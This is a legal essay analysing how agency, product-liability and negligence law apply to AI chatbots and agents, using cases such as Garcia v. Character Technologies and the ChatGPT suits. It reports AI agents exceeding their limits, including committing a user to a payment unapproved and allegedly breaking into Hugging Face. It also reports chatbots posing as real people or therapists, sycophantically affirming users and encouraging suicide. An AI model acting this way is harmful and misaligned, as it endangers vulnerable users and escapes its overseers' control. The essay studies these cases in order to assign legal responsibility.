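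*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, is the best-known scholarly case for treating AI like a human agent. Liability in many areas of law depends on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a company might escape liability by giving software a job that would expose a human employee to a lawsuit.

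Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to software. A court could presume that a program intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did, or could ask whether its conduct met a standard of reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would owe the duty, not the program itself. Ayres and Balkin use "agent" for something that acts on people's behalf and creates risks for others, and their argument does not depend on software being able to consent.

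In the warfarin case, a court could compare the chatbot's answer with what a careful pharmacy assistant would have said, without asking what the model "knew". The pharmacy chain could not lower the standard by replacing the assistant with a chatbot. But a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than people do may still make some that no careful person would make. The chain is liable for those mistakes if the court judges each answer separately, but it may not be if the court asks whether it took reasonable steps to reduce the overall risk, which is the test Ayres and Balkin propose for copyright. A court that compares the chatbot with a person would still have to choose between these tests.

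Yao borrows more of agency law's machinery, while making clear that AI systems are not co-agents in the full legal sense. The proposal sorts harmful steps by how the person and the AI were working together:

- If the user set the goal and the AI agent chose the means, Yao compares the AI agent to an independent contractor. The user is generally not liable for means they neither controlled nor approved. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the AI agent take a risky step without asking.
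- If the AI gave advice and a person acted on it, Yao compares the person to a professional relying on a consultant. A lawyer who files a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented should have checked them, but the developer may share the blame if the interface presented them as real.
- If the AI pursued a goal that nobody had given it, Yao calls this a computational frolic. The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

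A court would use the log of the interaction to sort each step, looking for a goal the user had set, a chain of smaller tasks linking that goal to the harmful step, permission for the step, and the user's confirmation if the step was high-risk. The Davos sponsorship was a means of getting Heyneman to Davos, so Yao uses the comparison with a contractor and asks why the AI agent could commit him to a large payment without his approval. If the log is missing or selective, the court could hold that against whoever controlled the logging.

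This is a practical way to find out what happened, but it has a gap as an argument from agency law. When an employee goes on a frolic, the employer is excused but the injured person can still sue the employee. An AI agent cannot be sued, so Yao turns to product liability to hold the developer liable. The reason for excusing the user comes from agency law, but the case against the developer depends on whether the AI is a product and whether its design was defective.

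### Consent, assets and the missing employer

Consent is the most basic obstacle to treating software as a legal agent. An agent's consent matters because it brings duties to the principal, and software cannot owe duties. This obstacle remains even though courts infer human consent from conduct, and a model that accepts some tasks and declines others arguably behaves much like someone who consents. Alexander and colleagues explain that when a thing causes harm, the law usually looks for a person to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal. Even a lawsuit that names an object as the defendant, like an 1828 case against 422 casks of wine, decides who is entitled to the object without blaming it.

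Software has no assets. If a court treated the program as the only wrongdoer, as Air Canada seemed to propose, the claimant would have nobody to collect from, which is a good reason to reject that approach. The program's lack of assets is a poor reason to refuse to hold the company liable, since one purpose of employers' liability is to compensate people whom an employee could never afford to pay. Unlike an employee, the program also has no money or job at stake.

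I find no easy answer in existing doctrine to a further problem, which is deciding whose employee the AI would be.

 

Someone who uses ChatGPT or a general AI agent sets its task, and so looks like the principal. A stranger harmed by the AI would then sue the user, while a harmed user would be complaining about their own agent. But the developer decides through training how the model goes about any task and can change or withdraw it, and control over how work is done is the usual mark of an employer. Yet the developer does not employ the user, and the AI is not doing the developer's own work. This is much less of a problem for a customer-service chatbot, which does the work of the company that deploys it, so the argument that the AI should be treated as an employee is stronger against a pharmacy chain that deploys such a chatbot than against OpenAI.

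### What AB 316 takes away from defendants

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It does not call AI an agent or make a company liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee. It also creates no new claim, so the plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong.

The statute bars a developer from arguing that its AI agent's own "choice" breaks the link between the company and the harm, but still lets it argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent did. The two arguments can be hard to tell apart because the same evidence might support either. Judges will have to decide when a foreseeability argument is only the barred argument in different words.

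AB 316 also covers people who merely used the AI, which conflicts with part of Yao's proposal. Yao would excuse a user whose AI agent went on a frolic. In California, that user could not rely on the agent's autonomy as a defence, but could still argue that they took reasonable care or that the developer deserves more of the blame.

### Chatbots accused of practising a profession

Some plaintiffs claim that a chatbot has done work the law reserves for licensed people. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has moved to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" and so cannot practise law.

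OpenAI's description of ChatGPT agrees with the Restatement, but it does not settle who was using the tool, or for what. OpenAI is a legal person, so the insurer can argue that the company practised law by using ChatGPT. OpenAI's better argument is that the woman was representing herself, as she was entitled to do, and used ChatGPT as she might have used a book of legal forms.

Escher and colleagues explain that courts deciding what counts as practising law generally look at what a service does, not the medium it uses. Anyone may give general legal information, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. In 1999 a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and other documents, amounted to practising law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer.

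Escher and colleagues also turned 65 cases in which courts had found unauthorised practice of law into questions for 23 models, and classed 58.4 per cent of the answers as legal advice reserved for lawyers. Claude Haiku 4.5, released while Anthropic's published principles still treated legal advice as a hazard, gave far less of this advice than Claude Fable 5, released after the company had dropped that restriction. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy, because the models differ in other ways, but it supports the view that how readily a chatbot acts as a lawyer reflects its developer's decisions.

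Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, makes a similar accusation about medicine. A state enforcing its licensing rules does not ordinarily have to prove that anyone lost money or fell ill, whereas an insurer has to show why a breach of those rules entitles it to damages. Character Technologies could argue, as OpenAI does, that software cannot practise a profession, but that would not answer a complaint about the company's own conduct in offering the service. If a chatbot character tells a user that it is a licensed psychiatrist, a court can consider whether the company misled the public without deciding whether software can practise medicine. A better argument for the company would be that users understand the characters are fictional. Whether they do depends on what the characters tell them and what notices appear with them.

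### California's suit over OpenAI's AI agents

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

This theory concerns OpenAI's own conduct before the break-in, so the state does not have to show that the AI agents were agents in law. If human employees had broken into another company's computers during a test, OpenAI could have argued that they acted outside the scope of their employment. The same argument would not help OpenAI against a claim about safeguards, because safeguards are supposed to prevent AI agents from going beyond their assigned task.

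Foreseeability is likely to be central, since AB 316 still lets OpenAI contest it. OpenAI might also argue that AB 316 does not apply, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff here is the state, not Hugging Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state may be able to use the agreement as evidence, since it would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have expected a security failure. The state would still have to connect the missing safeguards to this break-in.

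## Whether a chatbot is a product

Anyone who sues under strict product liability has to show that a product injured them. If a judge decides that a chatbot is a service, or that the complaint is about the ideas in its answers, the claim fails, often before the company has to hand over any evidence. The injured person is then left with other claims, such as negligence.

This limit follows from judges' reasons for creating strict liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article by Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center, traces the doctrine to Roger Traynor, a California Supreme Court justice. Traynor argued in 1944 that buyers could no longer judge mass-produced goods for themselves, and that manufacturers were better placed to prevent injuries or insure against them. The court adopted strict liability in 1963. The argument is weaker for services such as haircuts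 and legal advice, because the customer usually deals directly with whoever does the work and can more easily prove what went wrong. Judges exclude ideas because authors and publishers might hold back useful books if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful they had been.

### The mushroom guide

The leading case on whether ideas can be products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts fell severely ill after relying on a reference book to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the publisher, arguing that misleading information made the book a defective product. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. It held that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not.

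Courts had already made an exception for aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like instruments. The Ninth Circuit compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It also said that software might be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". A chatbot that tells a patient on warfarin that they can take ibuprofen resembles both the failed software and the mushroom guide, because it has produced the wrong result and that result is information the patient reads and believes.

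The readers' negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no general duty to check the facts in the books it publishes. A chatbot company would struggle to rely on that part of the ruling, because Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas a chatbot's answer has no outside author.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if people obtain and use them in a sufficiently similar way, but services never count. The Restatement takes no position on software, though its commentary notes that sales law treats mass-market software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. States can write their own definitions, and Ohio's covers only tangible things.

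### Judging a platform one feature at a time

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California oversees the federal lawsuits over social media and children's mental health. She applied these rules to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube when she decided a motion to dismiss in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* on 14 November 2023.

The companies argued that their platforms were services, while the plaintiffs argued that they were products. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected both "all or nothing" positions. She gave no weight to the fact that the companies employed "product managers". She also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the apps were tangible because they buzz and vibrate, since it is the phone that buzzes and vibrates.

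She considered each allegedly defective feature separately, asking whether people obtain and use it as they would something tangible, and whether the complaint depended on what users were reading or watching. She compared parental controls to child-resistant medicine bottles and television channel locks, and limits on session length to kitchen timers. A company could add either feature without removing any posts, so she allowed the plaintiffs to sue over their absence. She also allowed claims about obstacles to deleting an account and about filters that alter faces. The lack of a label on edited photos was a closer question, because a label is tied to the image's content, but she allowed that claim to the extent that it concerned the tool's design.

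The method suits chatbots less well than social media. Before Gonzalez Rogers reached the product question, she had excluded many of the alleged defects, including the recommendation algorithms, under Section 230 or the First Amendment. Most of the remaining defects concerned access to the platforms, time spent on them and the tools they offered. Those features can be separated from the posts, which other people wrote, whereas a chatbot's main feature is that it composes the text itself.

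### What Megan Garcia alleged

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of the method on a chatbot. The facts below are allegations that never went to trial.

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He also used a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room, and he left his school's junior basketball team. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. Setzer wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of the characters and could not go a day without it.

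His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could "come home right now". The character asked him to. He died by suicide that day.

Garcia, his mother, complained about the conversations and about the app itself. The characters stuttered, said "Uhm", displayed the moving dots that show someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. The company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content.

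### What the Garcia order decided

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on 21 May 2025. Florida's highest court has never defined "product" for product liability claims, so she looked at how other judges had handled apps. Her closest Florida authority was *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case held that the app was a product because the claim arose from its design and not from any idea expressed in it.

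This is thin support. *Brookes* is a trial court decision, although Gonzalez Rogers had described it as an appellate one. Conway also relied on a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended that case before any judge adopted the recommendation.

Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within the app. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the missing age checks and reporting tools, the lack of a filter and the human mannerisms as design. Some of these design features are easier to separate from the chatbot's words than others.

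| Complaint | Nearest physical comparison | Does judging it require judging the words? |
|---|---|---|
| No check on users' ages | A medicine bottle without a child-resistant cap | No |
| No way to report a problem | A lift without an alarm button | No |
| No way to exclude indecent content | A television without a channel lock | Partly, because someone has to decide what is indecent |
| Characters that seem human | None that is close | Partly; typing dots are a display feature, but "I am a real person" is a sentence |
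| Sexual conversations and remarks about suicide | A book or film | Yes |

Many accounts leave out the second half of the holding. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reported only that the chatbot platform "is a product subject to product liability law". *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, by the lawyers Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), includes the limit. Conway did not hold that a chatbot's answers are products, which matters to anyone who wants to cite *Garcia* in a case about a single wrong answer given to an adult.

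She decided only that Garcia could try to prove a defect, not that one existed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

### Google as the maker of a component

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. But a company that supplies a part can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the part was defective, or if the company played a substantial role in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. For example, a tyre company may have to pay for a crash caused by its defective tyre, even if it did not build the car.

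The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on an earlier conversational model, LaMDA. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left that November to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with computing power. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

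Conway held that using technology similar to LaMDA would not by itself make Google a component maker, since Google had published that technology. But Garcia also alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, ran on Google's architecture and could not have operated without Google's processors. Those allegations were enough to keep Google in the case as a possible component maker.

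Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, partly because Google's own researchers had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider evidence of how Google responded to those warnings. A general warning about language models also does not by itself show that Google knew a particular app was defective.

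If other courts accept the component theory, it could affect developers that license their models to deployers. In the warfarin case, the customer could sue the developer as the maker of a defective part. A developer that only licensed a general model would reply that the model had no defect and that the pharmacy chain decided what to use it for. Google's alleged involvement in Character.AI went much further than licensing a general model.

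### The other claims and the settlement

Conway dismissed only one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts reserve that claim for outrageous conduct, which usually involves physical contact, and Garcia was neither the target of the conduct nor a witness to it. Garcia herself dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

The claims that went forward included negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. The unjust enrichment claim concerned the subscription fees and personal data the companies had obtained from Sewell. Another claim relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a child. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that point and allowed the founders to raise it again after 90 days.

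After the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

### The argument that a chatbot is a service

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. The user receives no copy of the model, which runs on the company's computers and which the company can change overnight. A Los Angeles judge wrote in the California social media cases that services are "typically shaped to the needs of the customer". A chatbot's answer fits that description better than a manufactured good such as a kettle does, because each answer responds to one person's request.

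Google makes a related argument in *Gavalas v. Google*. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, his father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini claimed to be conscious, called itself Jonathan's wife, sent him on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport and then encouraged him to end his life. Google responds that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

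On 15 May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have been published. In April the wiki listed Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi as assigned to the case. In 2025 she dismissed product claims against TikTok and YouTube because the parents suing had not clearly identified the product or the defect, according to the law firm Dechert. That ruling suggests that a complaint naming particular features of Gemini would have a better chance before her than one about "Gemini" in general.

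The argument that a chatbot is not a product because its outputs change has force. A jury can examine one kettle and learn about every other kettle of that design, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, one of which may be excellent. Because some people use a chatbot to write code and others treat it as a spouse, it is also hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of it.

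Companies can also cite *Rodgers v. Christie*, a 2020 federal appeals decision about a statistical model that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A mother sued the model's designer after a released man killed her son. The appeals court held that the model was not a product, partly because "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not products. Most of what a chatbot provides fits that list. The decision is not binding precedent even in its own circuit, and Gonzalez Rogers distinguished it because nobody had sold the model commercially. But a chatbot resembles that model more than a parental control does.

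Mitruka, writing about social media, replies that companies confuse the product with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. On this view, millions of users get the same model, training and safeguards without dealing with a person at the company, which is the situation Traynor wanted strict liability to cover. Variation in the output does not rule out a defect either. A brake that fails once in ten thousand stops is still defective, and engineers can test how often it fails.

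That answers the point about variation better than the point about ideas. People agree on what counts as a brake failure, but to count a chatbot's failures, someone has to decide which answers are bad, and on many subjects that means judging the ideas in them.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta* and what the label adds

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, one of many state cases over allegedly addictive platforms. The jury never considered the product claims because the Los Angeles judge had rejected them on a demurrer. She held that the platforms were not products because nobody can touch them and everyone uses them differently. She thought negligence was flexible enough for the new technology, and that using product law would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", according to SCOCAblog.

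Another Los Angeles case had the opposite result. Families whose children had bought fentanyl through Snapchat sued the app's owner, Snap. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and allowed the product claims to proceed past the demurrer. California's appellate courts have not yet settled the disagreement.

A plaintiff who can win in negligence may not need the product label. The label's most obvious benefit is that the plaintiff need not prove carelessness, which would help most against a company with good records, such as the one that won in Hangzhou. This benefit is smaller for design defects than for manufacturing defects such as a cracked part, because many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and the available alternatives, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful.

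The label also settles whether the company owed the user a duty. After Gonzalez Rogers classed the features as products, she found the existence of a duty "straightforward", since manufacturers owe one to their users. A negligence plaintiff in a suicide case must overcome the usual rule that no one has a duty to stop another person from self-harm. Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app was like a hospital's custody of a patient. She found a duty only because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, and another judge could disagree.

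Finally, product liability extends to companies that the injured person never dealt with, including sellers and component makers. When one company builds a chatbot and another offers it, this may be the most important benefit to plaintiffs of classifying it as a product. When one company does both and its internal documents show that it knew of the danger, as plaintiffs allege in several of these cases, a negligence claim may work almost as well.

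Plaintiffs continue to plead both product liability and negligence. On 4 November 2026, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, alleges that she came across Gemini in a search on her school-issued laptop and was soon exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. It also alleges that Gemini helped her plan her suicide. The case is now in federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

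### When the sentence itself is the harm

Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this reasoning would bring everything a chatbot says under product law, because every answer depends on the chatbot's design. The errors in the mushroom guide were also possible only because of how Putnam chose and checked its books, and the readers still lost their case. But if courts treat every complaint about words as a complaint about ideas, product law will cover little more than a chatbot's sign-up page and settings, and will exclude its answers, which are most likely to hurt someone.

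A more workable approach is to look at what the company would have had to change. In a case that Gonzalez Rogers relied on, a girl sued Omegle, a website that paired strangers for video chats, after it matched her with an adult man. The court reasoned that Omegle could have stopped matching children with adults without reviewing anything its users said.

Sewell's last exchange fits this approach more easily than it first appears to. The character's reply was dangerous because of who was reading it and what he had written before. It was not false, and it would have been harmless in another user's fantasy story. Garcia could therefore argue that the app needed a mechanism to interrupt role-play when a child showed signs of suicidal thinking, much as a power saw needs a cut-off. The *Gavalas* complaint similarly alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times for sensitive queries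 and nobody intervened. A flagging system that triggers no response is a design problem whatever ideas Gemini expressed. Google's evidence about hotline referrals would then bear on whether the design was defective, not on whether there was a product.

The warfarin answer is harder because the customer's complaint, that the chatbot consulted no drug database, concerns how the system works. But Putnam could also have hired a mycologist to check its book, and the court still did not treat the book's contents as a product. Her injury, like that of the mushroom pickers, came from believing a false statement. Her best argument is that people use the chatbot as pilots use a chart, to look up a fact with one right answer. Even for charts, the Restatement's commentary describes misrepresentation as the better way to treat false information, so she would be unwise to rely on product liability alone.

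Suppose a chatbot persuades an adult that fasting for a month is spiritually valuable, and he collapses. If only a different opinion about fasting would have helped, his complaint is about an idea, even if he describes the model's training as its "design". He would have a better product claim if he had mentioned fainting to the chatbot and it had no safeguard for medical emergencies.

### Legislated answers in Europe and the United States

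The European Union has settled part of this by statute. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, defines "product" to include software, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Under the recitals, software counts as a product whether customers install it, reach it over a network or pay for it as a service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT would therefore do little to help the company under the directive.

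The recitals also state that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. This preserves the result of *VI v Krone* (2021), a case much like *Winter*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that false advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction.

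A European court will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer about warfarin is the behaviour of software or a piece of information. The directive does not expressly resolve this. The better reading is probably that a chatbot differs from an e-book, because its software produces the answer and does not merely store what an author wrote. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, which would make little sense if the rules did not cover anything a system generated. But a company could argue that the horseradish advice would still not be a product if a chatbot had written it.

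The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a passenger in Moffatt's position could not recover under it. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The old rules continue to govern earlier products. If a developer keeps replacing the model behind a chatbot while keeping the same name, the parties may well dispute which product the user was using and when it reached the market.

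US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn, among other grounds. Companies nationwide could no longer argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, but they could still raise the First Amendment, which Congress cannot override by statute. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

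## What would make a chatbot defective

Even if a court treats a chatbot as a product, the plaintiff must still prove that it was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a missing screw in a kettle. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself. A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a hidden danger in something it sells. The chatbot suits mostly allege design defects and failure to warn rather than manufacturing defects, because the model that gave a harmful answer is usually the same one that answers everybody else.

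### Thirty-three suits before one judge

The largest group of cases to raise these questions is the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Coordination brings suits from different California counties before one judge, who manages the exchange of evidence and rules on the motions they have in common. The suits remain separate, so each plaintiff still has to prove an individual injury, and the judge can order separate trials.

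The Superior Court of California coordinated twelve suits on 3 February 2026 (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank (which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams), opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). It may grow further, since plaintiffs' lawyers at a July hearing predicted 50 or more suits (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

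No court appears to have ruled on a demurrer in these cases. The February order paused all challenges to the complaints until a judge took over the group, and the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still unresolved in December. A ruling could affect many families at once. In the state's coordinated social media litigation, the judge ruled on a single demurrer to a master complaint and three short complaints that relied on it (Superior Court of California, *Social Media Cases*, 2023).

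The best-known suits in the group concern Adam Raine, who was 16, and Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Adam's parents sued on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had gradually become his "confidant and therapist" and never stopped the conversations in which he discussed suicide. Zane's parents sued on 6 November 2025. They blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT's upgrade to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They allege that when he indicated on his last morning that it was time to die, ChatGPT replied with an affectionate farewell.

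### What an ordinary user expects

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it as intended or in some other foreseeable way. Jurors can apply this test from their own experience. They don't need an engineer to know that a car should not explode while stopped at a traffic light. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this test.

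In 1994, California's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases in which users know from everyday experience how safe a design should be. For a chatbot, much will depend on how the lawyers describe the expectation. Jurors can easily answer whether an ordinary user expects a chatbot to encourage a suicidal teenager, but they will have little basis for deciding how safe a chatbot should be in general, because people use chatbots in such different ways.

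OpenAI could object that the narrow question describes an outcome, not a design, and that any product that injures someone has disappointed expectations. But the same is true of the exploding car, and courts accept the test there. The objection is stronger when harm builds up over months of replies that each look harmless, because few jurors have a settled idea of how much encouragement a chatbot should give someone who is slowly losing touch with reality.

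Users' expectations are also unstable when the company can replace the product overnight. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, used ChatGPT for emails and work for nearly two years and formed his expectations from those earlier versions. He alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT then changed without warning, and he blames it for a delusional disorder.

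### Weighing risks against benefits

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. In many states the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, a practicable change that would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful. In California, once plaintiffs prove that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Plaintiffs there can also plead both tests.

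One can easily describe an alternative design for a kettle, such as a handle with a second rivet. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) expresses doubt that chatbots fit this analysis, because no specific piece of programming produces a specific output. The article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses certain words.

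The plaintiff needs to show only that a different design would have produced dangerous replies less often, not why the model produced a particular word. An expert could test this by running the same conversation through the chatbot several thousand times, with and without a proposed safeguard, and counting the dangerous replies. But the experiment can't show how the user would have responded to the safer version. If it had replied differently early in the conversation, the user might have written something different later.

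### The alleged defects and their alternatives

The petition for coordination covered eight suits, all about GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The table lists the main defects the plaintiffs allege. No court has found that any of these defects exist. The Raine and Shamblin families propose one of the alternative designs, which is to end dangerous conversations. The others are examples of what an expert witness might suggest.

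| Alleged defect | Alternative design |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy: ChatGPT mirrored and affirmed users' emotions, even when they were delusional or in despair | Train and test the model to disagree when agreement is dangerous |
| Memory: ChatGPT stored intimate details from earlier conversations, which deepened users' dependence on it | Leave memory off by default, or keep intimate details out of it |
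| Human-like manner: ChatGPT imitated human empathy | Use a plainer style and never claim to have feelings |
| Continuing to talk after signs of danger | End the conversation, direct the user to help or alert a person |
| Shortened testing: OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safety tests | Test for longer before release, including conversations that last for weeks |

The plaintiffs have good evidence that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company explained the following month that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. People at OpenAI therefore made a choice that produced more flattering sentences, even though nobody wrote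 those sentences, and they could reverse it. The episode is weaker evidence in the case of Adam Raine, who died two weeks before the update came out. His parents need evidence that the earlier version was also too sycophantic.

Memory is harder to judge because it could also make a chatbot safer. A system that forgets each conversation cannot detect that a user has grown more desperate over a month. A plaintiff can complain without contradiction that ChatGPT both remembered too much and missed a pattern, since a company could use old conversations to detect danger without using them to make the chatbot sound like a close friend. But the plaintiff's expert would have to show that such a design works.

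A jury would have to weigh the benefits of a chatbot's human-like manner. Many users, including some in distress, find a warm reply easier to understand and act on than a curt one. The complaint is stronger if it targets particular behaviour, such as the chatbot telling a user that it understands him better than his family does.

Shortened testing differs from the other alleged defects because it isn't a feature of the product. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google launch. Whether the design was defective depends on how safe the model was, regardless of how thoroughly OpenAI tested it. The allegation matters more to the Raines' negligence claims, which depend on how carefully the company behaved. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for negligent design and negligent failure to warn alongside the strict liability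 claims.

Some plaintiffs who survived face an extra obstacle outside California. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* reports that a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because that state's product liability law requires a physical injury. That rule might have been a problem for Brooks, whose alleged injury is a delusional disorder.

### What OpenAI has answered

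In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death and attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms prohibited use by anyone under 18 without a parent's consent and any use for self-harm. It said that Adam had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Misuse is a limited defence in product law because a maker has to allow for misuse it can foresee. A chair maker can foresee that children will climb on its chairs, and a chatbot maker can foresee about as easily that teenagers will ignore its terms of service. The petition cites survey evidence that the share of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled between 2023 and 2024.

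The referrals to help are a better answer for OpenAI because they are evidence that it had built a safeguard that often worked. The Raines can reply that a system able to detect danger 100 times could have done something other than repeat the same advice. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

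The copyright comparison shows that OpenAI had the technical means to refuse, but not that refusing was the right design. Someone wrongly refused a song lyric loses very little, while a suicidal person may be badly harmed by losing the only conversation they were willing to have.

### One bad answer, or too many

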